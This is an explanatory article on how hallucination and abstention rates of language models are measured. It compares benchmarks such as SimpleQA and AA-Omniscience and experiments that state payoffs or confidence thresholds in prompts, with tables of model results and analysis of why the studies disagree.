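| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 64.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.3% | 59.6% | 42.8% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 3.5% | 23.8% |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 had almost the same selective risk, about 46%, but GPT-5 answered more than two and a half times as many questions. Abstaining more often did not make Opus 4's answers more reliable than GPT-5's. It may still have made them much more reliable than if Opus 4 had answered every question, but the table doesn't show whether it did because it doesn't include the answers Opus 4 withheld.

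### Four measures and two "hallucination rates"

Suppose a model gets c questions right, gets i wrong and leaves n unanswered. Researchers report at least four different rates from these counts:

- accuracy, c / (c + i + n);
- accuracy on attempted questions, c / (c + i), which is 1 minus selective risk;
- errors over all questions, i / (c + i + n);
- errors over questions not answered correctly, i / (i + n).

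The term "hallucination rate" is used for two different measures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses it for the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, counts only the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer, and reports the share of these that it answered wrongly.

GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and left 63.2% unanswered. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted was 43% (16.0/36.8). Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 25% (20.8/84.0).

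Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models from different companies on the same questions in February 2026. They published each model's average score with no penalty, which equals its accuracy, and with a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, so all four measures follow, give or take some rounding:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted | Errors over all | Errors over not correct |
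|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 72% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 53% | 44% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 51% | 47% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 55% | 30% | 48% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 21% | 77% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 43% | 21% | 25% |

GPT-5-mini has the lowest accuracy and the lowest score on both hallucination rates. GPT-5 is more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 but does worse on the other three measures. Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini answer almost every question, so nearly all the questions they don't get right are ones they answer wrongly. Both therefore score 97% in the last column, although o4-mini gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro to 28%.

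The SimpleQA papers combine accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions into an F-score, their harmonic mean. This equals 2c / (2c + 2i + n), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Wei and colleagues point out that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is more than 50% sure. In practice the cutoff is lower. Answering one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, where p is the chance of being right, so guessing helps whenever p is above half the current F-score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose F-score on SimpleQA Verified was 55.6%, the cutoff is about 28%. For a model with an F-score of 20%, it is 10%, so weaker models gain from guessing at lower confidence than stronger ones.

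### Asking a model for the answers it withheld

Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with two prompts. The standard prompt contained only the question, and the second added that only correct answers earn credit and that the model should make its best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
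| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini was right on only about 9% of the questions it had at first declined to answer, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. The 9% comes from dividing its 5.8-point gain in right answers by the 61.7% of questions it newly answered, which assumes that its other answers stayed the same.

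Some of the original answers probably changed, since models often answer differently on a second attempt. The o4-mini results give a rough idea of how much this matters, because that model had few questions left to guess on and its accuracy moved by only 0.4 points between the two settings. Even if such changes shifted GPT-5-mini's 5.8-point gain by a full point in either direction, between 8% and 11% of the withheld answers would still have been right.

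GPT-5-mini was more likely to abstain when its answer would have been wrong. In the standard setting, it gave about 73% of the correct answers it could have given (16.0 out of 21.8) but only 27% of the incorrect ones (20.8 out of 76.7). Treating "answered" and "declined" as two levels of confidence gives an AUROC of 0.73. A finer measure of confidence might rank the model's answers better, because this one treats all answered questions alike.

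The abstentions were also worthwhile under almost any penalty for wrong answers. For every 100 questions, GPT-5-mini gave up 5.8 right answers and avoided 55.9 wrong ones, which raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a tenth of the credit for a right one.

By contrast, o4-mini left only 2.6% of the questions unanswered in the standard setting, too few to show whether it abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the standard setting was due to its abstentions rather than to a weaker ability to answer the questions.

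A similar but rougher estimate is possible for Claude Opus 4.5. It left about 33% of the questions unanswered in the standard setting, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was prompted to guess. If it then answered nearly every question, about 27% of the additional answers were right, compared with 55% of the answers it gave in the standard setting. By this estimate, Opus 4.5 withheld many more right answers per abstention than GPT-5-mini.

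### AA-Omniscience and the latest rates

The first version of AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of professional and academic knowledge, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were ambiguous or too easy. The researchers acknowledge that this could favor models related to GPT-5.

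Unlike SimpleQA, the test explicitly invites abstention. The prompt instructs the model to make clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but doesn't specify how much better abstaining is than answering incorrectly.

The grader has a fourth option, partially correct. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that contains the right answer can also count as not attempted. In one example from the grader's instructions, the question is who devised the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the right answer is Carl Ginet. The model writes that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Ginet.

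The headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions and partial answers counted as zero. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore L = 1, which puts the confidence threshold at 50%. Only three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no model came close to doing this. Even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

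Most of those models and the original question set are now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Artificial Analysis' own standings for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which it launched in October 2026, include each model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, with 11%. Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

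For two of these models, the missing figures can be calculated from the published ones. Fable 5.1's net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 10%, which makes its hallucination rate about 22/32, or 69%. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or partly answered about 37%.

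| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than roughly half the credit for a right one. Argon's accuracy is not listed among the top results, but its net score was no higher than Fable 5.1's 46, and its hallucination rate was 4%. It therefore got at most about 48% of the questions right, and declined or only partly answered at least about half.

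A low hallucination rate therefore does not show that a model knows much. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In earlier standings from Artificial Analysis, for the first version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%.

The hallucination rate can also get worse when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered half of the 10% of questions that it had declined or partly answered, it would get 73% right and still get 22% wrong. But its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%, because the new right answers drop out of the denominator. Artificial Analysis includes both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, with weights of 10% and 5%, so this improvement would lower their combined contribution from about 8.4 points to 8.2.

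### Why an abstention rate is hard to interpret

A model can abstain more often than another because it knows less or because it requires more confidence before answering. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%, but the answers they withheld and volunteered don't establish that GPT-5-mini required more confidence. If both models were well calibrated, GPT-5-mini's minimum confidence for answering was between 9% and 43%, and Opus 4.5's was between about 27% and 55%. Both could have used a minimum of 35%, in which case GPT-5-mini abstained more only because it reached that confidence on fewer questions.

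A well-calibrated model may still seldom abstain. Wei and colleagues asked several models each SimpleQA question 100 times and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the two roughly matched, so the frequency of an answer was a usable measure of the model's confidence. Yet in the main test, o1-preview declined only 9.2% of the questions and got 48.1% wrong. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, all of them overstated it.

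Abstention rates also vary with prompts and test conditions. In September 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reported a 52% abstention rate on SimpleQA for GPT-5-mini, listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini, compared with 63% in the 2026 rerun. Its accuracy on attempted questions was much more stable, at 46% and 43%. The published figures don't show whether the difference in abstention came from the model's settings, a change to the model or the grading. A 10-point gap between two models tested by different groups could easily have the same causes.

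Graders can change too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience, and updated a fourth. Most tested models' scores on its overall index moved by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. The index combines many tests, so the effect on abstention rates alone could have been larger or smaller.

Abstention rates from SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience don't carry over to a chatbot that can search the web. A model with a search engine can look up an obscure birthday instead of guessing or declining, so whether it abstains depends on what it finds and how much weight it gives the source. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified when models can use tools, and they recommend the benchmark only for testing what models can recall without them. AA-Omniscience also excludes tools.

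## Experiments that tell the model what a wrong answer costs

SimpleQA gives the model no information about the penalty for a wrong answer, and AA-Omniscience specifies only that abstaining is better than being wrong. Given the penalty L, a model can calculate the confidence threshold t = L/(1 + L) and abstain below it. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 put the payoffs in the prompt, and all four found that models answered too often when the penalty was high. Their results differ on whether models abstain more at all as the penalty rises.

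### Exam questions with stated payoffs

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from MedQA (medical licensing exams), MMLU and GPQA. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each company, all now superseded. Abstaining scored 0. In the high-risk settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4, so the thresholds above which answering has a better expected score than abstaining were 0.89 and 0.80. In the low-risk settings, a right answer earned 8 or 4 points and a wrong one lost 1, so the thresholds were 0.11 and 0.20. Every question had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time and a model should never abstain in the low-risk settings.

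The table shows average scores on GPQA, the hardest of the three tests. A perfect score is 1 and always abstaining scores 0.

| Prompt | +1 / −8 | +1 / −4 | +4 / −1 | +8 / −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs not mentioned, no option to abstain | −3.66 | −1.59 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Payoffs stated | −3.47 | −1.52 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Payoffs stated, task split into three calls | −1.31 | −0.94 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

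Stating the payoffs hardly helped. The models got about 48% of the questions right when they had to answer, far below either high-risk threshold, yet they kept answering most of them. The researchers also tried a rule under which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. Answering could only lose points, but the models abstained on just 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the exam question with a pure gamble on one of four options, which required no knowledge or estimate of confidence, and wrote 100 versions of the prompt. Under the same extreme rule, the models now declined 93% to 99% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models could reason about expected values but often failed to do so when they also had to solve a problem and judge their own answer.

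They therefore split the task into three calls, shown in the last row of the table. The first answers the question, the second estimates the probability that the answer is right, and the third receives that probability with the payoffs and decides whether to answer. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent benefit. With separate calls, the models calculated expected values explicitly far more often. At 95% confidence and a penalty of 8, for example, answering is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points, so the model should answer. In one sampled reply that skipped this calculation, a model at the same confidence decided that the potential loss outweighed the gain.

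Splitting the task also helped two reasoning models. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.41 with a single prompt that included the payoffs and −0.23 with separate calls. o3-mini scored −1.74 and −0.52.

Even so, all six of the main models still scored below zero on GPQA in both high-risk settings. GPT-4o scored −0.05 at a penalty of 8 but −1.12 at a penalty of 4, even though errors lose fewer points there. This would happen if many of its confidence estimates lay between 0.80 and 0.89, because it would then answer those questions at a penalty of 4 and abstain on them at a penalty of 8. Splitting the task makes a model act on its confidence without making that confidence accurate. In the low-risk settings, splitting slightly lowered the scores because the models still declined some questions on which a guess was worth making.

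### Open rubrics on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested newer models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. Their open rubric gives the model both the threshold and the payoffs, so it doesn't have to derive the threshold from a penalty. At t = 0.75, in the wording Moon quotes, they tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and explain that an abstention is scored as 75% correct. At t = 0, they tell it never to abstain.

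Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered under thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one. At 0.5, all four models scored above zero, the score for always abstaining. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so more than 25% and 10% of their answers, respectively, were wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, though a model with accurate confidence estimates would also score below zero if it gave the threshold too little weight.

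The experiment mainly tested which scoring rules would reward a developer for reducing hallucinations. The researchers used a simple consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two replies agree. If they do, the system gives the first reply, and otherwise it says "I don't know". The researchers treated agreement as a rough sign of confidence, since a model that is guessing at a date will often guess differently the second time.

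The table gives scores per 100 questions, without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

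The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring (the first column of scores). Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 19 wrong ones, but accuracy reflects only the lost right answers. A company that competes on accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the check out.

When the rule was stated, the check raised every score. When L = 1, it still withholds inconsistent answers, which helps because errors lose points. When L = 0, errors carry no penalty and the prompt forbids abstaining, so the researchers changed the final step to have the model choose the better of its two replies.

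The check also raised scores when the researchers penalized errors without telling the models (the column for an unstated rule with L = 1), so the penalty alone is enough to favor it. Stating the rule adds the gain at L = 0, because the system can then use the rule to decide when to guess. That gain is only 1 or 2 points, and it comes from a different procedure that chooses between two attempts. The check also uses three calls per question instead of one, and the experiment did not adjust for this difference.

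The same table shows how much the models gained from being told the penalty. Without the check, stating the rule at L = 1 raised Grok 4's score by 20 points, GPT-5's by 13, Claude Opus 4.5's by 7 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 3. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, adding the check without stating the rule helped more than stating the rule alone. For the other two, both changes helped about equally.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

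Wang and colleagues got a very different result with a framework called RiskEval. They tested ten models, mostly smaller or cheaper ones such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, the threshold is 0.99. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the Diamond subset of GPQA, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For HLE and GSM8K, they used 128 questions at each penalty.

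The researchers told the model the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and the reply "ABSTAIN", then asked for its best answer and a numerical confidence. They never mentioned a threshold. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose, abstention stayed low and almost flat, and average stated confidence and accuracy hardly changed. Adding an instruction to use this confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if it was too low, made almost no difference.

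They use policy consistency to measure whether a model acts on its stated confidence. This is the share of questions on which the model's decision matches the one the threshold rule would give for the confidence it reported. If a model reports 80% confidence and answers, the decision is consistent at L = 3, where the threshold is 0.75, and inconsistent at L = 10, where it is 0.91.

The next table covers HLE at penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divide each score by 1 + L so that scores can be compared across penalties. Always abstaining scores 0, and getting every answer wrong scores between −0.91 and −0.99.

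| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

For the last column, Wang and colleagues ignored the model's decision about whether to answer and withheld every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. This raised the score of all ten models on HLE, so the models' stated confidence contained information that was not reflected in their decisions.

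All ten models still scored below zero, because too many of the answers the rule released, those with at least 91% stated confidence, were wrong. On HLE, the models answered when their own stated confidence called for abstaining, and that confidence was itself far too high. GPT-5-nano scored −0.004, but its low average confidence suggests that the rule withheld nearly all of its answers, so the score isn't evidence of good calibration.

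High policy consistency can result from overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency on HLE, at 62%, because its stated confidence was often high enough for it to answer. It also had the worst score of the ten models, −0.462, when the researchers applied the threshold rule.

The mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its decisions is clearer on GPQA Diamond. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-nano's decisions matched the rule on only 0.5% of the questions. It kept answering even though its stated confidence averaged 68%, well below the threshold. Stated confidence was more accurate on this test, and three of the ten models scored slightly above zero under the rule. On GSM8K, most models answered nearly every problem correctly, so there was little to gain from abstaining. GPT-5-nano was underconfident there, so applying the rule withheld correct answers and lowered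 its average score across all penalties from 0.434 to 0.425.

All these figures are limited because policy consistency compares a model's decisions with its stated confidence, which may differ from its internal confidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions to answer might fit the internal confidence better than the stated confidence.

### Rewards for abstaining and norms of humility

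A penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining can produce the same threshold, but a model may respond to them differently. *I-CALM* varied the two separately. Its main experiments used GPT-5 mini, at minimal reasoning effort, on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. In all the payoff schemes below, a right answer earned 1 point. The model first answered or said "I don't know". If it abstained, it then gave its best guess, so the researchers could check whether the answers it withheld were right or wrong.

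If a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns r, answering has the higher expected score when p is above (L + r)/(1 + L). The table compares the threshold this formula gives for each prompt with the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered. The last column shows results with an added system prompt containing five principles, described below.

| Penalty | Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage | Coverage with principles |
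|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not mentioned | 0 | 87.8% | not tested |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 73.7% | 67.2% |
| 1 | not mentioned | 0.50 | 84.8% | not tested |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Adding a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, with no reward for abstaining, raised the threshold from 0 to 0.5 but lowered coverage by only 3 points. A reward of 0.2 for abstaining lowered coverage by 11 points without a penalty and by 16 points with one. Raising the reward to 0.8 lowered coverage by only another 3 or 4 points. Moon interprets these results as showing that whether the prompt rewards abstaining matters more than the size of the reward.

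GPT-5 mini answered 76.7% of the questions at a threshold of 0.2 and 84.8% at a threshold of 0.5. A model that followed the threshold would abstain less at 0.2, but GPT-5 mini abstained more, apparently because the scoring rule at that threshold offered points for saying "I don't know".

More extreme penalties and rewards widened the contrast. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of the answers it would have got wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 left that share at 47%, although the model now needed confidence above 0.99 to justify answering. Raising the reward to 40 increased the share to 78%. Abstaining then earned 40 times as much as a right answer, so the model should never have answered, yet it still gave 68% of the right answers it could have given.

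The five principles tell the model to be truthful, to treat topics with respect and humility, to avoid assumptions without evidence, to take responsibility for its words and to value reason and clarity. None of them mentions a threshold. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, adding the principles lowered coverage from 68.9% to 56.4% and reduced the error rate among the answers given from 42% to 36%. The model withheld 64% of the answers it would have got wrong, up from 48%, but also 19% of those it would have got right, up from 10%. Each principle also reduced the error rate when used alone. The principles about humility and truthfulness each cut it to 38%, and the one about evidence cut it to 37%.

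These abstentions were selective but still too few for the stated payoffs. At a threshold of 0.7, answering is worthwhile only if at least 70% of the answers are right, and GPT-5 mini got 64.5% right even with the principles. It earned 0.34 points per question with them and 0.24 without them, but would have earned 0.40 by always abstaining.

For GPT-5 mini, a confidence cutoff applied outside the model worked slightly better than the full prompt. The researchers asked the model for a confidence with each answer, without mentioning payoffs or principles, and withheld the least confident answers until coverage was again 56.4%. The error rate among the remaining answers was 32%, compared with 36% for the full prompt. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the full prompt had the lower error rate, though the difference for Gemini was less than a percentage point.

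### Why the studies disagree

The results of Kalai and colleagues differ too much from those of Wang and colleagues for noise to explain the gap. Grok 4 left about 4% of SimpleQA questions unanswered when the prompt stated no rule. When the prompt stated a threshold of 0.5, it scored 22 points per 100 questions. It got 49% right when told always to guess, and presumably no more than that when it could abstain. If so, it gave at most 27 wrong answers per 100 questions and left at least 24 unanswered. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives an increase in unanswered questions from about 7% to at least 18%. Wang and colleagues saw no comparable increase at far higher thresholds.

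Differences between the models could explain part of this. Kalai and colleagues tested frontier reasoning models, while RiskEval mainly used smaller or cheaper ones, and the two main experiments had no models in common. But these differences can't explain all of it, because GPT-5-mini barely reacted to RiskEval's penalties yet responded to scoring instructions in other experiments. It almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers counted, and its coverage on PopQA varied by 23 points across the payoffs in the table above.

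The questions also differ. SimpleQA and PopQA ask for single facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't. HLE, GPQA and GSM8K mostly require it to work through a problem, which leaves it with an answer to give. GPQA also lists options, so the model always has an answer to pick. The models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* abstained too little on GPQA, even when answering could only lose points. However, GPT-5 mini also did not respond to a hundredfold increase in the penalty on PopQA, so models can respond weakly to penalties on factual recall too.

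Wording is probably the most important difference between the prompts. RiskEval's prompt stated a penalty, gave no credit for abstaining and asked for the model's "best answer". The open rubric named the threshold and offered credit for abstaining. The *I-CALM* results show that this credit can matter much more than the penalty, which fits the flat abstention rates in RiskEval. But credit doesn't explain why abstention continued to rise between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9 in the SimpleQA experiment, because every prompt there offered it. Naming the threshold may explain the rise. Kumaran and colleagues also found that large models such as GPT-4o abstained more as an instructed threshold rose. Kalai and colleagues report similar results from a small trial with penalties in place of rewards, which suggests that the form of the payoff mattered less in their prompts. Their published example of a penalty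 prompt also states the threshold.

Wording alone isn't enough, though, since Moon's small open models barely responded when the open rubric changed the threshold. The evidence suggests that frontier models can respond to a threshold when the prompt names it, and that many models respond poorly when they have to derive it from a penalty. None of the four studies varied model, questions and wording together, so this remains an inference. Running RiskEval's prompt on SimpleQA with Kalai and colleagues' four models would test it directly.

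### Whether users would state a threshold

People who ask a chatbot about a drug dose don't state a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and go back to guessing when it doesn't. GPT-5-mini's switch to guessing on SimpleQA shows how much a model's behavior can differ with and without a stated rule.

In ordinary use, a model has to judge the stakes from context. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing an elevator's weight limit is far more dangerous than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Wu and colleagues give the example of a patient whose other illnesses make a treatment mistake more serious. Neither study tested whether models that follow numerical payoffs also become more cautious when given such cues. A test could leave the scoring rule unstated and penalize errors according to the situation, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, but its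 designers would have to decide how bad each error is.

The objection is weaker against the proposal to change benchmarks. Developers already optimize for leaderboards that give no credit for abstaining, and a stated penalty for wrong answers would remove that reason to prefer models that guess. The objection does not apply to a company that builds a medical or legal service on a language model, because the company can choose a threshold and put it in every prompt without involving its users. The company could also apply the threshold outside the model, which raised scores for all ten models on HLE, but it would have to correct the model's stated confidence first.

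A stated threshold is useful for calibration research even if users never write one, because researchers can compare the model's decisions with a known cutoff. However, the results only show how the model behaves under explicit scoring, so researchers need a separate test to measure its caution in ordinary conversation.

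## A test of whether abstention follows the threshold or the wording

If a model abstains more when a prompt states a confidence threshold, the threshold may not be the cause, because a scoring rule also draws attention to the option of declining. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a study of engineering problems, acknowledges this about its own prompt, which set a penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer. Moon designed an experiment to separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of being reminded that declining is allowed.

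In Moon's account, a model must meet three conditions to follow a stated threshold and gain from it. It must have abstention available as a reply, compare the threshold with a probability of being right, and have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it. An instruction that spells out how to abstain meets only the first condition, but this may be enough to raise the abstention rate.

### One added line against a higher threshold

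The main experiment used 12 checkpoints (saved versions) of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one from each of three post-training stages of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. It used 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA.

Moon varied two parts of the prompt independently on 500 of these questions. The prompt either stated no scoring rule or used Kalai and colleagues' open rubric with a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. It also either included or left out the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

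| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | Line, no rule | Line, t = 0.5 | Line, t = 0.75 | Line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
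| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 0.75, adding the line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more. With the line present, stating a rule raised abstention from 54% to over 90%, so the models reacted to the rule but not to the number in it.

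Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, so the flat result with the line is weak evidence by itself. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise but fell instead. Moon also tested eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the line, four of these, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

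Other wordings also had larger effects than the threshold. All but one of the prompts below state a threshold of 0.75 or an equivalent penalty.

| Prompt | Mean abstention |
|---|---|
| Open rubric plus the "I abstain" line | 91% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Paraphrase that offers 0.75 points for "I don't know" | 35% |
| Penalty of 3 points, with 0 for "I don't know" | 24% |
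| Open rubric alone | 20% |
| Paraphrase that says to abstain unless more than 75% sure | 10% |
| Open rubric plus a request for a reply of a few words | 9% |

The "I abstain" line both names a way to decline and restricts the form of the reply, and Moon's design can't fully separate these effects. Asking for a short reply lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know" raised it, so naming a way to decline is the likelier cause of the line's effect.

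### Format effects in other studies

A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain had an even stronger effect in *I-CALM*. It cut coverage on PopQA from over 95% to 29% for GPT-5 mini and to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of the answers it would have got wrong, but also 53% of those it would have got right. Asking for a confidence score raised coverage. When the researchers removed that request from their full prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%.

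Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems to mark true or false. When the researchers added a third option, "Unknown", the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by about 20 points, even though every problem had a definite answer. Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost as large an effect. One model wrote that the word was a placeholder for uncertainty, so the models apparently treated any spare option as a way to abstain. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

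When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. The researchers take this as evidence that the abstentions were an artifact of the prompt. That accuracy is above the 50% expected from guessing but below the 79% the models scored on all the problems, so the models did tend to decline the harder ones. Without a stated payoff, it's hard to say whether abstaining at 66% accuracy is a mistake.

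Kim and Jung (2026) found that changing an instruction had a much larger effect than changing the size of a penalty. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, they removed the right option from multiple-choice math problems and allowed models to abstain. On problems that GPT-5-mini had reliably solved in their original form, it chose a wrong option about 13% of the time whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. With the penalty fixed at 1, an instruction to abstain if no option was valid reduced such choices from 23.5% to 12.8%. The model's lack of response to the penalty's size isn't necessarily a failure, because every remaining option was wrong, so abstaining was the best choice at any penalty.

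A model can also respond to the threshold and still abstain too much. Moon notes that in the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. Those questions had four options, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right.

### Decisions that fixed confidence cannot explain

Moon also compared each model's decisions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, looking for questions that the model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints did this on an average of 13.5% of the questions. The share ranged from 1.4% for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the released OLMo 3.

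Some of these reversals may be noise. Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at t = 0.75, with some randomness in token choice. OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions. Many of its decisions were apparently close, so a small change in the prompt could reverse them. The experiment also can't rule out that the threshold changed the model's confidence.

With the line, reversals occurred on only 0.2% to 7.6% of the questions, so the flat abstention rate is largely consistent with a model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. Such a model would be following its instructions but would be badly underconfident about some of its answers.

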